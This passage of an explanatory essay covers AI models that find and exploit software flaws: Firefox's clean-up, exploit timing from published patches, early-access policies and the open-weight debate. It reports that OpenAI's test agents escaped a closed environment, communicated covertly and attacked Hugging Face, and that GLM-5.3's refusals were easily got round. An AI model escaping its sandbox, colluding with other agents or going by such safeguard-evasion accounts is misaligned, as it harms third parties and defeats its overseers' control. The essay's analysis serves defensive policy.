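Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as serious, 80 as moderate and 11 as minor. A serious rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Human experts and automated testing tools had missed some of the 271 flaws for 15 or 20 years.

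The result also depended on Mozilla's software and staff. Mozilla had already built software that gave a model one file at a time, ran its tests, threw out findings that did not reproduce and removed duplicates. It started with Opus 4.6, and monthly fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could put it straight into the same system. More than 100 people then wrote, reviewed or tested repairs, and Mozilla says they worked long days. A project with two volunteers might have been unable to work through the same list of flaws.

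It is hard to say how much safer Firefox became. Mozilla does not build exploits to check which flaws an attacker could use, a single flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, and no one knows how many flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding suggests that a defender gains most when both sides' tools find the same flaws and the defender repairs them first, which is what Anthropic hoped would happen.

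An earlier redesign also protected Firefox. Researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox by the same general route, and Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser to close the route instead of repairing each case. In the records of the AI searches, Mozilla's engineers saw many attempts to use this route. All of them failed, even though Firefox's code is public and the model could read exactly how the defence worked. This is good evidence for step 5 of the argument, that defenders need robust systems more than secret ones.

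### Every fix is also a clue

When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see roughly where the flaw was. Users who have not installed the fix become more exposed, because the flaw is still on their computers and its location is now public. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

The gap was tolerable while this detective work was slow. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Mandiant looked in 2020 at 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after publication, and that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix.

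Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, measured how fast a model could do the same work. They gave the model, Mythos Preview, 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. For each fix, it saw the change to the code and both versions of the program, but not Mozilla's private report on the flaw. It produced a crash for 14 of the flaws and a working exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Half of the fixes had reached users 19 days or more after appearing in Mozilla's public code.

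They repeated the test with 21 fixes to the kernel, or core, of Microsoft Windows. Its source code is secret, so the models had to work from the finished program, which is much harder to read.

| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Full exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

The Windows exploits each gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer and cost about $2,000 on average. Keeping the source code secret may have slowed the model but did not stop it. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those.

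Both tests leave out part of a real attack. The Firefox test used only the component that runs programs, without the sandbox around it. An attacker also has to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic, which sells the models, ran the tests itself with its safeguards switched off.

Epoch AI's test in the autumn answers several of these doubts. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) attacked the complete Firefox browser using GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. They gave the model only what was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, opening a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read a file on the user's computer. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

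The researchers had spent more than $100,000 to get to that point, mostly on experiments and building a realistic test environment. This would put off a casual criminal, but a gang could spread the cost. If it spent $100,000 on preparation and then attacked one release a week for a year, each release would cost about $2,900.

The six successes out of six are not directly comparable with eight out of 18, because Xiao and colleagues assigned the model one fix at a time, while Ament and colleagues let it use any fix, so one weak point per release was enough. On the most recent versions, the model also needed another, unpublished flaw. That flaw was in the browser five to six months after Mozilla's clean-up, so either the April search had missed it or somebody had introduced it since. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it.

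Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Most of Chrome's code is public too, so secrecy does not explain the difference. Ament and colleagues think the attacks might still succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

The time for which users are exposed is the patch gap minus the time an attacker needs to build an exploit.

| Patch gap | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
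|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 28 days | 29.5 days |
| 19 days | None | 17 days | 18.5 days |
| 7 days | None | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | None | None | 12 hours |

In the table's first column of results, a monthly release schedule is safe, which is why many software companies adopted one. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly releases, and the table suggests that this removes most, but not all, of the exposure. Users also remain exposed until they install the fix. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for organisations that is faster than most, takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of enrolled computers and does not force a restart until day 11.

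A developer can also shorten the gap by keeping the fix secret until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues advise. The secrecy has to last only days, but the secret may still leak. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes an open-source developer who found that his own AI agents could locate a flaw before the public fix existed, given only a rough idea of what it was about. A developer who asks colleagues in a public chat channel for help with an urgent repair may therefore reveal enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

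Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of flaws by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out whole types of error. Rewriting them takes much longer than speeding up releases, but it gives attackers no clues.

Navy A would be in a good position because it owns every copy of its ship detector and could replace them all in a day, so a repair would give Navy B almost nothing to exploit. Owners of hospital scanners and factory controllers are in the worst position, because they may be able to install updates only during a yearly maintenance visit or when the manufacturer allows it. If AI finds and repairs 400 flaws in a month, attackers receive up to 400 new clues about flaws that these owners may not yet have fixed.

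### Who gets early access, and for how long

Project Glasswing gave its members a lead of four to five months, from April until GLM-5.3's weights came out. Mozilla benefited from most of that lead because it shipped most of its fixes within weeks. A manufacturer that updates its devices once a year got no lead by the head-start calculation, because its fixes would arrive more than seven months after attackers had a comparable model.

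The other limit is who gets access. A reader commenting on the Schneier post identifies the developer as a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for OCaml, a programming language, and reports that he publicly asked for Glasswing access. The reader adds that small projects like his do not yet have the strongest models. The professor was using an ordinary Claude account and DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. Large companies build their products from thousands of such components, so excluding the maintainers also leaves vulnerabilities in the members' own software.

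Anthropic could admit many more people, but each new member adds an account that an attacker might steal. RAND found the same trade-off with algorithmic insights. As a compromise, members could search outsiders' code and hand over tested repairs. Ben Asher and colleagues did this for Firefox in February, and Mozilla's engineers told them that small test cases, full demonstrations and proposed fixes made the reports usable.

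Z.ai chose a shorter restriction. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access during that time. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

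Two weeks is shorter than the 19-day gap in the Firefox study, so a partner that found a flaw on the first day often could not have delivered the repair to users before the weights were public. The time was better suited to testing Z.ai's safeguards, which included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. But screening and monitoring work only on Z.ai's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them and train it not to refuse.

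GLM-5.3's refusals were weak even before anyone removed them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same techniques all failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor, but Ament and colleagues do not, and they met no refusal from Z.ai or any other provider when they told GLM-5.3 that their attack was a security exercise. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai also found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for all users, but Z.ai cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

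The delay still set a useful precedent. If the next Chinese laboratory waits three months and invites the makers of browsers, operating systems and hospital equipment, they will have time for repairs. Restriction by American companies alone lasts only until a foreign developer publishes something comparable, as Anthropic found. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, written by a software developer, made the same point when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version. It argues that little time remains, that models can find and write most of the repairs, and that the hard part is getting people to install them.

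### The case for publishing the tools

Defenders who are not on anyone's list can use open-weight models, which give them the same privacy and control that armed forces value. Graphistry, which makes software for security investigators, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier.

The American government has put defensive tools in public hands. DARPA ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The rules required the finalists to publish their systems.

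The part of such a system that finds flaws is as useful to attackers as to maintainers, but attackers have little use for the part that writes a repair and checks that the program still works. Published repair tools should therefore help defenders more than published search tools do. They should also improve with little effort from their owners, if other projects can swap in a better model as easily as Mozilla did. However, the contest's planted flaws were probably easier than those left in Firefox. Even when a system repairs a flaw in 45 minutes, users still have to install the repair.

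Hugging Face became the best-known example of open-weight defence in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its own AI agents' hacking ability in a closed environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

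This is a single case, and Delangue runs a business that depends on open models. The agents had also broken in before anyone stopped them, so the episode shows that an open-weight model can help with the response, but it is weaker evidence on whether one can keep a strong attacker out. One likely advantage of GLM-5.2 is that it rarely refuses requests, since a company under attack needs a model that will read hostile code.

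Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's claim overstated. He thinks developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

Delangue and Papadatos seem to have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face runs its own systems and can change them the same day, so it can use a published defence as quickly as a criminal can use a published attack. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers, and perhaps for a regulator, so a free model that finds flaws in its equipment is of little use when its staff aren't allowed to fix them. Releasing a strong hacking model therefore moves risk from organisations that can update quickly to those that can't, which already faced more risk. This is a better argument for helping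 hospitals replace and isolate old equipment than for a ban, since a ban in one country would not have kept GLM-5.3 off the internet.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

If similar models had given attackers a decisive advantage, the damage should be visible by now. The public evidence is limited and mixed.

Criminals were interested in GLM-5.2. Within about a week of its release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in real attacks were not very good. He thought most criminals lacked the skill to use the models on a large scale. Ament and colleagues spent $100,000 before their cheap attacks worked, which also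 suggests that having a model is not enough, because much of an attack's cost lies elsewhere.

By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and favours them, cited this as a reason not to ban such models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with any AI company, and the victim sees only the intrusion. Companies can also take months to discover a break-in.

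In late October, so many critical flaws were announced in GitLab and other widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that this was when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. But he took the reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, because the teams were busy making repairs. A successful search by defenders would produce a flood of announced flaws, which attackers would also welcome. The following week, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance halted withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions, though Lambert cautions that the cryptocurrency industry had a long history of large thefts before AI.

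The reader's comment on Schneier's blog also cites Mandiant's M-Trends report for an average time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploit a flaw a week before its fix appears. But a few very early attacks can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the fix. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus seven days, yet faster updates would protect users against nine of the ten.

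The year's best-documented attack by autonomous AI agents, on Hugging Face, came from a test environment at OpenAI, a closed developer, so no policy on open weights would have prevented it. Investigators could reconstruct the attack from OpenAI's records of what its agents did, but nobody will have such records for an attack with a downloaded model.

Researchers could learn a good deal without knowing which model an attacker used if investigators published three dates for each break-in: when the fix became visible, when the attack began, and when the victim installed the fix or would have. If shared models mainly help attackers turn published fixes into attacks faster, more attacks should come in the first few days after a fix, and organisations that update within a day should suffer few of them. If the models mainly help attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, fast updaters should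 suffer nearly as much as everyone else.
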